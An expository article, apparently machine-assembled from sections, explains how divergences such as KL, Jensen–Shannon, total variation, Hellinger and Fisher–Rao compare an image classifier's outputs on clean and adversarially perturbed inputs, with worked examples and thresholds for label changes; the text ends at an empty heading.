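# Comparing clean and adversarial inputs by the divergence between a classifier's output distributions

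## What does it mean for two inputs to look alike to a classifier?

An image classifier takes a picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and truck. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes a person hardly notices can make a good classifier name the wrong class. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Most later work counts how often the label is wrong, but one can also measure how much the probabilities change across all the classes. A measure of how much two probability distributions differ is called a divergence. Researchers have used divergences to score a model's robustness (its resistance to such alterations), to train models to be more robust, and to detect attacks.

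### From pixels to probabilities

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as an array of 3,072 numbers. A neural network turns that array into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. They can have any size and either sign, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

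$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that is usually 1. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the scores sum to 1. The resulting vector is the network's output distribution for that image.

Suppose a network with three classes, cat, dog and truck, gives a clean photograph of a cat the output distribution p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). At temperature 1, logits of (3.81, 1.39, 0) produce this output. So do logits of (103.81, 101.39, 100), because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves the converse, that two sets of logits with the same output differ only by a constant. The output therefore determines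 the gaps between logits. At temperature 1, the gap between two classes equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by log(0.90/0.08), or about 2.42.

Temperature stretches or shrinks those gaps. At $T = 2$ the same cat logits give roughly (0.69, 0.21, 0.10), while at $T = 0.5$ cat gets 0.99. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove, using the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$, that the output's entropy, a standard measure of its uncertainty, rises with temperature. The class probabilities become nearly equal at very high temperatures, and the top class gets nearly all the probability as the temperature approaches zero. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change either. This matters for any measure built on outputs, because a difference in temperature alone can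 make two networks that agree on every label assign quite different probabilities.

### Small changes and wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier labels it wrongly. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives much the same definition in its taxonomy of attacks, describing an altered sample that is similar to the original, for instance by some distance metric, and that changes the prediction to suit the attacker.

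The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change an input. It usually caps the change to each colour value separately, which is called an $\ell_\infty$ bound. The typical budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A perturbation budget of 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 255, is small both to the eye and relative to the distances between real photographs. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) estimates by eye that a perturbation becomes visible at about 16 steps and that a person can no longer make out the class at about 30. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, so an attack within the budget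 cannot move a training image even halfway to one with a different label.

The cap is still only a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), one image of a horse remains plainly a horse after a comparatively long perturbation, because the direction of the change matters as much as its length. The paper treats measuring perceptual distance as an open problem.

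To find adversarial examples, researchers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that stays within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update, which in slightly fuller notation is:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

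The loss $L$ measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on the true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. The attack, PGD, keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. It then applies the projection $\Pi$, which pulls back any value outside the allowed set $S$ around the original image, and repeats the process. Mądry and his co-authors restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

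The same paper states the usual defence as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximization searches for the permitted change $\delta$ to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum in a limited number of steps.

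Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because a weak one can make a model look more robust than it is. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, report that a model with high accuracy under PGD can fall easily to other attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with no defence scores 94.78 per cent on clean images and 0.00 per cent on images attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collects 98 defended models from the leaderboard at that budget. They average 87.49 per cent clean accuracy and 53.44 per cent robust accuracy, and the most robust model reaches 93.6 and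 75.28 per cent.

A perfect robustness score may not be the right target. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levels off near 90 per cent, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. In those cases the attack has changed what the picture shows, and a classifier that changes its answer is arguably correct. The 90 per cent figure is presumably an extrapolation, since none of Bunzel's models comes close to it.

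### Near in pixels, far in output

Two images can be close in their pixels or in the outputs a classifier gives them. Pixel distance measures how much their pixel values differ. Output divergence, meaning any measure of how far apart two output distributions are, measures how differently the classifier treats them. Much of the early surprise about adversarial examples came from finding that a very small change in pixels can cause a large change in the classifier's output.

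Szegedy and his co-authors trained a small network on handwritten digits from MNIST, then distorted the training images in two ways. Perturbations designed against the network, with an average size of 0.058 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3, about five times as large as the designed perturbations, caused errors on 5 per cent of the images. When they raised the noise to 1, a person could hardly read the digits, but a classifier still got about half of them right.

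Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation that needs only a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, because every change pushes it the same way. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε at 8/255, that is about $96m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and for weights of similar magnitude they would typically shift the score by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is less than $2m$ here. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that they are close enough for the reasoning to carry over. Their main evidence is that a single step along the sign of the gradient fools many kinds of model.

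Pixel distance can also be large between two inputs that look alike to a classifier. For example, two photographs of one cat from different angles can have very different pixel values, but a decent classifier gives both a high probability of cat.

Back to the cat whose clean output is p. Suppose one attack on the photograph produces the output q and another produces r:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Predicted class | Cat logit minus dog logit (T = 1) |
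|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, p | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | cat | 2.42 |
| Weak adversarial version, q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | dog | −0.11 |
| Strong adversarial version, r | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | dog | −3.88 |

"Weak" and "strong" describe only the effect on the output. Both altered photographs may be within the same budget of 8/255, and a person may be unable to tell either from the original. In the weak case, the network assigns nearly equal probabilities to cat and dog. In the strong case, it assigns a higher probability to dog than it assigned to cat for the original. Robust accuracy counts each as one error, but a divergence between output distributions can measure the difference.

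An adversarial example is by definition near its original in pixels, but it is only usually far from it in output, because the definition requires only a wrong label. The attack that Szegedy and his co-authors used looks for the smallest change that yields a chosen wrong label, so it probably stops soon after the label flips and produces outputs more like q. PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as the budget allows, which tends to produce outputs like r. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors also tends towards r. At a large budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it fooled one network on 89.4 per cent of images, and the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. After adversarial training, the error rate on such images fell to 17.9 per cent, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4 per cent.

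Two very different images can have an output divergence of zero, because the classifier reduces 3,072 input numbers to three probabilities.

### Which outputs to compare

"The divergence between clean and adversarial inputs" can mean several things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

The simplest reading compares the classifier's outputs for a clean image and an altered version of it, p with q or p with r, and uses no other images. Yu and his co-authors take this approach. For a given image, they search the changes allowed by the budget for the one that moves the output furthest from the original, and they treat a small maximum as a sign of robustness.

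Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, also start from such a pair, but make two changes. They average the outputs of an ensemble of four networks, trained in the same way as the attacked one but from different random starting points. Then they divide the distance between the two averaged outputs by the average distance between outputs for clean images of the two classes involved. They do this because a more confident model spaces all its outputs more widely, much as a lower temperature would. A value of 1 means the altered cat is as far from the original as an ordinary dog is from an ordinary cat. A value near 0 means the ensemble's output hardly moved, even though the attacked network's predicted class changed.

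Two images can therefore look alike to one classifier but different to a nearly identical one. Crawford and her co-authors regard the cases of near-zero divergence as blind spots of a single network, and they have some evidence for this. They built adversarial examples designed not to transfer to other networks, then applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, and 85.7 per cent reverted to the original label. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's chosen label 95.1 per cent of the time after the same changes.

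Another method compares a single output with its class centroid, a distribution that summarizes the outputs for a class such as cats. This measures how typical the output is, and it can disagree with the pairwise comparison. Suppose a clean but blurry image of a cat has the output (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), and an attack moves it to q = (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The attack flips the label while barely changing the output, so the two outputs are close to each other, but both are some distance from the cat centroid.

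One can also compare all the clean outputs, as a group, with all the attacked ones. The word "distribution" then has two meanings, because each output is a distribution over classes, and the group also has a distribution over possible outputs. A group comparison can miss an attack that makes every predicted label wrong. For example, suppose a test set has one cat with output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and one dog with output (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), and an attack gives each image the other's output. Both labels are now wrong, and each image's attacked output is far from its clean one, but the set of outputs and its average of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) are unchanged.

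The choice also depends on which images are available. A researcher testing a model has both the clean image and its altered version. Someone running a classifier in the field has only the image that arrived, so they have to compare its output with typical outputs for the predicted class or for clean images in general.

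## Which divergences are used, and how do they differ?

The choice of divergence affects how far an attack appears to move the classifier's output. The clean cat's output is p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the weak attack's is q = (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), and the strong attack's is r = (0.02, 0.97, 0.01). The strong attack moved the output seven times as far from p as the weak one did by one common measure, but only twice as far by another.

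Some divergences are metrics. A metric is zero only for identical distributions and has the same value in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from p to r never exceeds the distance from p to q plus the distance from q to r. Comparing two outputs through a third distribution, such as a class centroid, requires this inequality to bound the distance between the outputs using their distances to the third.

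All logarithms below are natural, so values computed with them are in nats. Dividing by log 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

*A Guide to Similarity Measures* (Levy, Shalom and Chalamish, 2024) interprets the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the expected excess surprise from using q as a model when the classes actually follow p. The surprise of a class is the negative logarithm of its probability, so less probable classes are more surprising.

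In the running example, cat is twice as probable under p as under q and contributes 0.90 × log 2, or 0.624. Dog and truck are less probable under p, so their terms are negative (−0.147 and −0.018), and KL(p‖q) is 0.459. Swapping the two outputs gives KL(q‖p) = 0.650, where dog has the largest term, 0.916, and cat's term is −0.312.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments because it weights each class's log probability ratio by the class's probability under the first distribution. If p is the clean output and q is the attacked output, KL(p‖q) weights by clean probability, so it grows most when an attack takes probability away from a class that was likely on the clean image. KL(q‖p) weights by attacked probability, so it grows most when an attack gives a lot of probability to a class that was nearly ruled out. The two values can differ widely when the clean output is very confident.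 For example, if an attack changes the output from (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) to (0.5000, 0.4999, 0.0001), KL(p‖q) is only 0.69 because the first class keeps half its probability, while KL(q‖p) is 3.91 because the second class becomes about 5,000 times as probable.

Either direction of the KL divergence can be larger. KL(q‖p) is larger than KL(p‖q), but for the strong attack the order reverses: KL(p‖r) is 3.24 and KL(r‖p) is 2.34, because r gives the cat class a probability of only 0.02. A paper that reports "the KL divergence" between clean and attacked outputs without giving the direction omits a choice that can change its numbers considerably.

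KL divergence isn't a metric, because it is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. For example, there are distributions p, q and r for which KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖r) is 0.46 + 1.15 = 1.61, about half of KL(p‖r), which is 3.24.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is also a KL divergence. For an image with true label y, it is −log q_y, which equals the KL divergence from a distribution with all its probability on y to the network's output. So when PGD raises this loss, it is maximizing a KL divergence measured from the true label instead of from the clean output. For the three cat outputs p, q and r, the loss is 0.11, 0.80 and 3.91.

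### Symmetric versions of KL

Adding the two directions gives symmetrised KL, which Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, lists as Jeffreys' divergence:

$$J(p,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum of the two directions equals 1.11 for the weak attack and 5.58 for the strong one. Some authors average the two directions instead, which halves these values. The sum is symmetric but isn't a metric, because the values from p to q and from q to r add up to only 2.82, less than the 5.58 from p directly to r.

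The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead compares each output with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The midpoint m of p and q is (0.675, 0.290, 0.035). The two KL terms are 0.145 and 0.108, and their average, JS, is 0.126. Since m assigns every class at least half the probability that p or q assigns it, no ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, so JS can't exceed log 2. If a fair coin decides whether to draw a class from p or q, JS is the average information that the class gives about the toss, which can't exceed one bit, or log 2.

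JS also violates the triangle inequality: the divergences from p to q and from q to r add up to 0.293 (0.126 + 0.167), less than the 0.494 from p to r directly. Its square root, called the JS distance, satisfies the inequality, as Levy and colleagues note. For the weak attack, the JS distance is 0.355. Papers and software use "Jensen–Shannon" for either quantity, so a value of 0.3 could mean a moderate change in the output or a large one.

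### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Total variation adds up the absolute changes in probability and halves the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance in this example is (0.45 + 0.42 + 0.03)/2 = 0.45. It is a metric and ranges from 0 to 1. It is also the easiest measure in this group to interpret, because it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two outputs assign to the same set of classes. Here that set contains only cat, whose probability drops from 0.90 to 0.45.

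Total variation does not depend on how a given amount of change is spread over the classes. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, illustrate this with ten outcomes, which could be the ten classes of CIFAR-10. One distribution gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and a second gives 0.2 to each of five. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but the KL divergence to uniform is 1.075 for the first and 0.693 for the second.

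The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2} = \sqrt{1-\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A class whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about 35 times as much to the squared distance as one whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.51, although both add the same amount to total variation.

 

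The Hellinger distance is a metric and equals 0.363 for the weak attack. It ranges from 0 to 1 when defined with a factor of 1/√2. Gibbs and Su omit this factor, so their version ranges from 0 to √2. They also warn that other authors use the same name for its square, which is not a metric. Definitions of total variation vary too, and some authors omit the factor of 1/2.

### The Fisher–Rao distance

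The Fisher–Rao distance treats output distributions as points on a curved surface and measures the shortest path between them along it:

$$d_{FR}(p,q) = 2\arccos\left(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}\right)$$

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, derive this formula for softmax outputs, with a view to using the distance as a training penalty. They hold the network's weights fixed and let the input x vary. Each small change dx in the input then has a squared length of

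$$ds^2 = dx^{\top} G(x)\,dx, \qquad G(x) = \sum_i p_i(x)\,\nabla_x \log p_i(x)\,\nabla_x \log p_i(x)^{\top}$$

The matrix G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the log-probabilities change as the input moves in each direction. A step that does not change the output has length zero, however many pixels it alters. The distance between two outputs is the length of the shortest path between them.

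One cannot use G as it stands, because it is singular. Only the gaps between logits affect a softmax output, and K classes have K − 1 independent gaps. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, G has 3,072 rows and columns but a rank of at most 9, so most directions in pixel space have no length at all. Picot and her co-authors therefore move the problem from pixels to the set of all probability vectors, and give each vector the coordinates

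$$z_i = 2\sqrt{p_i}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so the squares of the coordinates z_i = 2√p_i sum to 4, and every output lies on the part of a sphere of radius 2 where no coordinate is negative. The derivative of log p_i with respect to z_i is 2/z_i, and weighting its square by p_i = z_i²/4 gives 1. The Fisher matrix is therefore the identity in these coordinates, and lengths on the sphere are ordinary lengths. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, whose length is the radius times the angle between the points. The cosine of that angle is the sum of √(p_i q_i), so the distance is 2 arccos(∑√(p_i q_i)).

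The sum is 0.868 for p and q and 0.427 for p and r, which gives distances of 1.04 and 2.26. The distance is zero for identical outputs and reaches its maximum of π when no class has a positive probability in both. It is a metric, so it satisfies the triangle inequality, which is nearly an equality here. The distances from p to q (1.04) and from q to r (1.24) add up to 2.28, compared with 2.26 directly from p to r. The weak attack's output q therefore lies almost on the shortest path from the clean output p to the strong attack's output r.

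With two classes the output depends on a single logit gap h, and the formula becomes

$$d_{FR} = 2\left|\arctan\left(e^{h'/2}\right) - \arctan\left(e^{h/2}\right)\right|$$

This distance never exceeds half the change in the gap, and it comes close to that limit only near h = 0, where the two classes have nearly equal probability. Saturation can therefore hide changes in the logits. Moving the gap from 0 to 2 covers a distance of 0.87, while moving it from 8 to 10 covers 0.02.

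The Fisher–Rao formula gives the length of the shortest path between two outputs through all possible distributions. If a network can't produce some of the distributions along that path, the shortest path through those it can produce would be longer, so Picot and her co-authors go a little too far when they argue that only Fisher–Rao measures the actual distance between a network's outputs. Hellinger distance is, up to a constant, the straight line through the sphere between two outputs, and Fisher–Rao is the arc over its surface. The two differ less than this geometry may suggest. Since d_FR = 2·arccos(1 − H²) increases with H, they always rank pairs of outputs in the same order.

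### Probabilities near zero

Apart from the roots and the arc length, all these measures belong to one family, the f-divergences. Each has the form

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i q_i\, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)$$

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives KL, ½|t − 1| gives total variation, and ½(√t − 1)² gives squared Hellinger distance.

The function f also determines what a class contributes when one of its probabilities is zero. As Sason explains, a class with p_i = 0 adds q_i·f(0), and a class with q_i = 0 adds p_i times the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. For KL, f(0) is zero and the limit is infinite. For symmetrised KL, both are infinite. Both are ½ for total variation and squared Hellinger distance, and ½ log 2 for JS, so these three measures are bounded above.

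| Measure | Symmetric | Range | Metric | When one output's probability for a class nears zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | no | 0 to ∞ | no | no limit if that output comes second |
| Symmetrised KL | yes | 0 to ∞ | no | no limit |
| JS divergence | yes | 0 to 0.693 | no | stays finite |
| JS distance | yes | 0 to 0.833 | yes | stays finite |
| Total variation | yes | 0 to 1 | yes | stays finite |
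| Hellinger | yes | 0 to 1 | yes | stays finite |
| Fisher–Rao | yes | 0 to π | yes | stays finite |

A softmax probability can be very close to zero, but it is never exactly zero unless the computer rounds a tiny value down. Suppose a third attack, more extreme than the strong one, produces s = (0.0002, 0.9898, 0.01). A person reading the probabilities would see r and s as nearly the same confident mistake.

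| Measure, from p | Weak, q | Strong, r | Ratio of strong to weak | Extreme, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean output first | 0.459 | 3.240 | 7.1 | 7.383 |
| KL, attacked output first | 0.650 | 2.337 | 3.6 | 2.481 |
| Symmetrised KL | 1.109 | 5.578 | 5.0 | 9.864 |
| JS divergence | 0.126 | 0.494 | 3.9 | 0.540 |
| JS distance | 0.355 | 0.703 | 2.0 | 0.735 |
| Total variation | 0.450 | 0.890 | 2.0 | 0.910 |
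| Hellinger | 0.363 | 0.757 | 2.1 | 0.831 |
| Fisher–Rao | 1.04 | 2.26 | 2.2 | 2.51 |

Part of the spread in the ratios comes from taking square roots. Squaring the Fisher–Rao distance, for example, gives a ratio of 4.7, close to that of symmetrised KL. The rest comes from how sensitive each measure is to small probabilities. From r to s, total variation rises by 0.02, while KL(p‖·) more than doubles because every tenfold fall in the cat probability adds 0.90 × log 10, or about 2.07.

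A mean KL may reflect a few very confident errors more than the typical image. If 90 images in a test set of 100 behave like q and 10 like s, the mean KL with the clean output first is 1.15, and the 10 extreme images account for 64 per cent of it. They account for only 21 per cent of the mean Fisher–Rao distance.

Merging classes cannot increase an f-divergence, which is a case of the data processing inequality. If cat and dog were merged into a single class "animal", p and r would become (0.98, 0.02) and (0.99, 0.01), and the KL between them would fall from 3.24 to 0.004. A divergence therefore depends on the list of classes as well as on the images. It also doesn't account for which classes resemble each other, so moving probability from cat to dog changes it as much as moving the same amount from cat to truck, if dog and truck have equal clean probabilities.

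### Small changes and large ones

For very small changes most of these measures carry the same information. Write the attacked output as p + δ, where the changes δ_i sum to zero. When one expands the logarithms in KL, the first-order terms cancel because of that sum, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p+\delta) \approx \mathrm{KL}(p+\delta\,\|\,p) \approx \tfrac12\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}$$

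The sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence. By the same expansion, JS and squared Hellinger distance are each about one eighth of it, and squared Fisher–Rao distance is about equal to it. Sason describes the general rule that f-divergences behave locally like chi-squared, up to a factor that depends on f. Total variation is the exception here. Its f has a corner at 1, so it shrinks in proportion to δ rather than δ².

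Multiplying JS by 4 and halving squared Fisher–Rao distance puts them on the same scale as KL:

| Output compared with p | KL, clean first | KL, attacked first | 4 × JS | ½ × Fisher–Rao² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.09, 0.02) | 0.00063 | 0.00066 | 0.00064 | 0.00064 |
| Weak, q | 0.459 | 0.650 | 0.505 | 0.540 |
| Strong, r | 3.240 | 2.337 | 1.976 | 2.553 |
| Extreme, s | 7.383 | 2.481 | 2.162 | 3.159 |

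The four values agree to within a few per cent in the first row and differ by a factor of more than three in the last. They can't stay close as the distributions move further apart, because 4 × JS can't exceed 2.77 and half the squared Fisher–Rao distance can't exceed 4.93, while KL is unbounded. The approximation also requires each change in probability to be small relative to the probability itself. A shift of 0.01 is modest for a class that starts at 0.08, but the approximation fails for a class that starts at 0.0001, where the same shift is a hundredfold increase.

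*The Hellinger Bounds* locates the source of the disagreement more exactly.

*The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) proves that KL is at most a constant multiple of squared Hellinger distance if and only if the part of KL that comes from probability ratios above 4 is too. The largest ratio between p and q is 2. Between p and r, the ratio for cat is 45, and the cat term is larger than the total KL because the other two terms add up to a negative number.

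Picot and her co-authors state the link between Fisher–Rao distance and KL in two parts:

$$1-\cos\left(\frac{d_{FR}}{2}\right) \le \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12 d_{FR}^2 + O(d_{FR}^3)$$

The second is the local agreement in the table's first row. The left side of the first is squared Hellinger distance, so the inequality holds for changes of any size. A small KL therefore guarantees a small Fisher–Rao distance. When KL is 0.459, the distance can be at most 1.38, and for p and q it is 1.04. A small Fisher–Rao distance doesn't guarantee a small KL, because KL can grow without limit while the distance stays below π.

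### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality gives a similar guarantee for total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Pinsker's inequality uses the KL divergence to bound how much any class probability can have changed. If the KL divergence is 0.02, for instance, no class probability has risen or fallen by more than 0.10.

Pinsker's inequality has a short proof that merges the classes into two groups. The first group contains every class whose probability is higher under p, and the second contains the rest. Merging leaves total variation unchanged and can't increase KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for two groups. Let a and b be the first group's probability under p and under q. Holding a fixed, the derivative of KL with respect to b is (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, the derivative is at least 4|b − a| in absolute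 value, and integrating from a to b gives KL ≥ 2(a − b)². This is Pinsker's inequality, because a − b is the total variation. In the running example, the first group is cat alone, and KL is 0.459 before merging and 0.453 after, both above the bound of 2 × 0.45² = 0.405.

The bound on total variation for p and q is 0.479, close to the true 0.45. For p and r it is 1.27, which says nothing, as total variation can't exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's inequality is empty once KL reaches 2, and gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as an alternative for large values:

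$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}}$$

This yields 0.98 for p and r, or 0.95 with KL taken in the other direction, against a true value of 0.89.

KL can be large even when no probability changes much. For example, an attack on an input with clean output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) might move nearly all of truck's probability to dog, leaving truck with 10⁻³⁰. Total variation is only 0.01, but KL with the clean output first is about 0.64, more than for the weak attack that halved the cat probability. The softmax can produce such an output, though only with an extreme gap between logits.

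An upper bound on KL in terms of total variation requires a floor on the probabilities. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that if every probability is at least c and total variation is at most c/2, KL is at most (2/c)·TV². For the small change from p to (0.89, 0.09, 0.02), the floor is 0.02 and total variation is 0.01, the largest value the condition allows. The bound is 0.01, about sixteen times the actual KL. A confident classifier has a far lower floor, so the bound covers only very small changes.

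## How large must a divergence be before the predicted label changes?

The predicted label can change at a very small divergence and stay the same at a much larger one. The outputs (0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0.49, 0.51, 0) predict different classes, but the KL divergence between them is only 0.0008. From (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) to (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) it is about 0.64, yet both outputs predict the same class. So no single KL threshold separates successful attacks from failed ones. The same is true of total variation, which is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.49 for the second.

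For a given clean output, the smallest divergence at which the label can change depends only on the two largest probabilities, p₁ and p₂. The label changes when another class becomes more probable than the top one, and the second most probable class needs the smallest shift to do so. Computing this divergence therefore only requires finding the nearest output in which those two classes are equally probable.

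### Thresholds from the top two probabilities

Total variation is the easiest case. If the attacked output q has q₂ ≥ q₁, then (p₁ − q₁) + (q₂ − p₂) is at least p₁ − p₂. Neither bracket can exceed the total variation, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \ge \frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

Moving probability equal to half the top class's lead over to the runner-up reaches this minimum. For the clean cat input, with p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), that means moving 0.41 from cat to dog.

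For KL with the attacked output first, let Z = 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)². Define an output q* that gives each of the top two classes √(p₁p₂)/Z and every other class pᵢ/Z. These probabilities sum to 1, and substituting them into the definition of KL gives, for any q,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) + \tfrac12 (q_2-q_1)\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} - \log Z$$

If q₂ ≥ q₁, neither of the first two terms on the right can be negative. What remains is the threshold:

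$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge -\log\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)$$

The output q* reaches the threshold exactly. For the clean cat input, q* is about (0.482, 0.482, 0.036) and the threshold is 0.586. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) lists this threshold along with those for total variation, squared Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence.

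With the clean output first, the nearest tie comes from averaging the top two probabilities and leaving the rest alone. To see why, split KL into a part that depends on the combined probability of the top two classes and a part that depends on how they share it. Averaging keeps the combined probability fixed and so adds nothing to the part that depends on it. As for the sharing, the top class starts with more than half and has to come down to half or less, and stopping at exactly half costs least. The minimum is

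$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \ge p_1\log\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2\log\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

which for the clean cat is 0.547 − 0.145, or 0.402. The weak attack's output, q = (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), does change the label, so it has to exceed every threshold. It does, but not by much:

| Measure, from p | Smallest value that can level cat and dog | Nearest tie | Weak attack, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.410 | (0.490, 0.490, 0.020) | 0.450 |
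| KL, attacked output first | 0.586 | (0.482, 0.482, 0.036) | 0.650 |
| KL, clean output first | 0.402 | (0.490, 0.490, 0.020) | 0.459 |
| Hellinger | 0.343 | (0.487, 0.487, 0.026) | 0.363 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.98 | (0.487, 0.487, 0.026) | 1.04 |

The label can't change below these thresholds, but a divergence above them doesn't guarantee that it has changed. Suppose an attack turns p into (0.45, 0.28, 0.27). The total variation is 0.45, the same as for q, and KL is larger than for q in both directions (0.472 with the clean output first and 0.742 with the attacked output first). The predicted class is still cat, because the probability it lost was split almost equally between dog and truck. With three classes, a total variation above 0.567 from p does force a change of label, since cat can't stay on top with less than a third of the probability. KL with the clean output first, however, can grow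 indefinitely while cat stays on top.

Thresholds also vary widely between images. With the clean output first, the KL threshold is 0.0002 for (0.51, 0.49, 0) and 0.658 for (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), so the divergence of 0.64 in the opening example was slightly too small to change that label. As the top probability approaches 1, this threshold approaches log 2, while the threshold with the attacked output first grows without limit. Temperature changes the thresholds too. At T = 2, the clean cat's total-variation threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.24, and the weak attack's total variation falls from 0.45 to 0.27. The average divergence over a test set is therefore a poor guide to how many labels changed unless one also knows how large the clean leads were.

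### From a threshold to a guarantee

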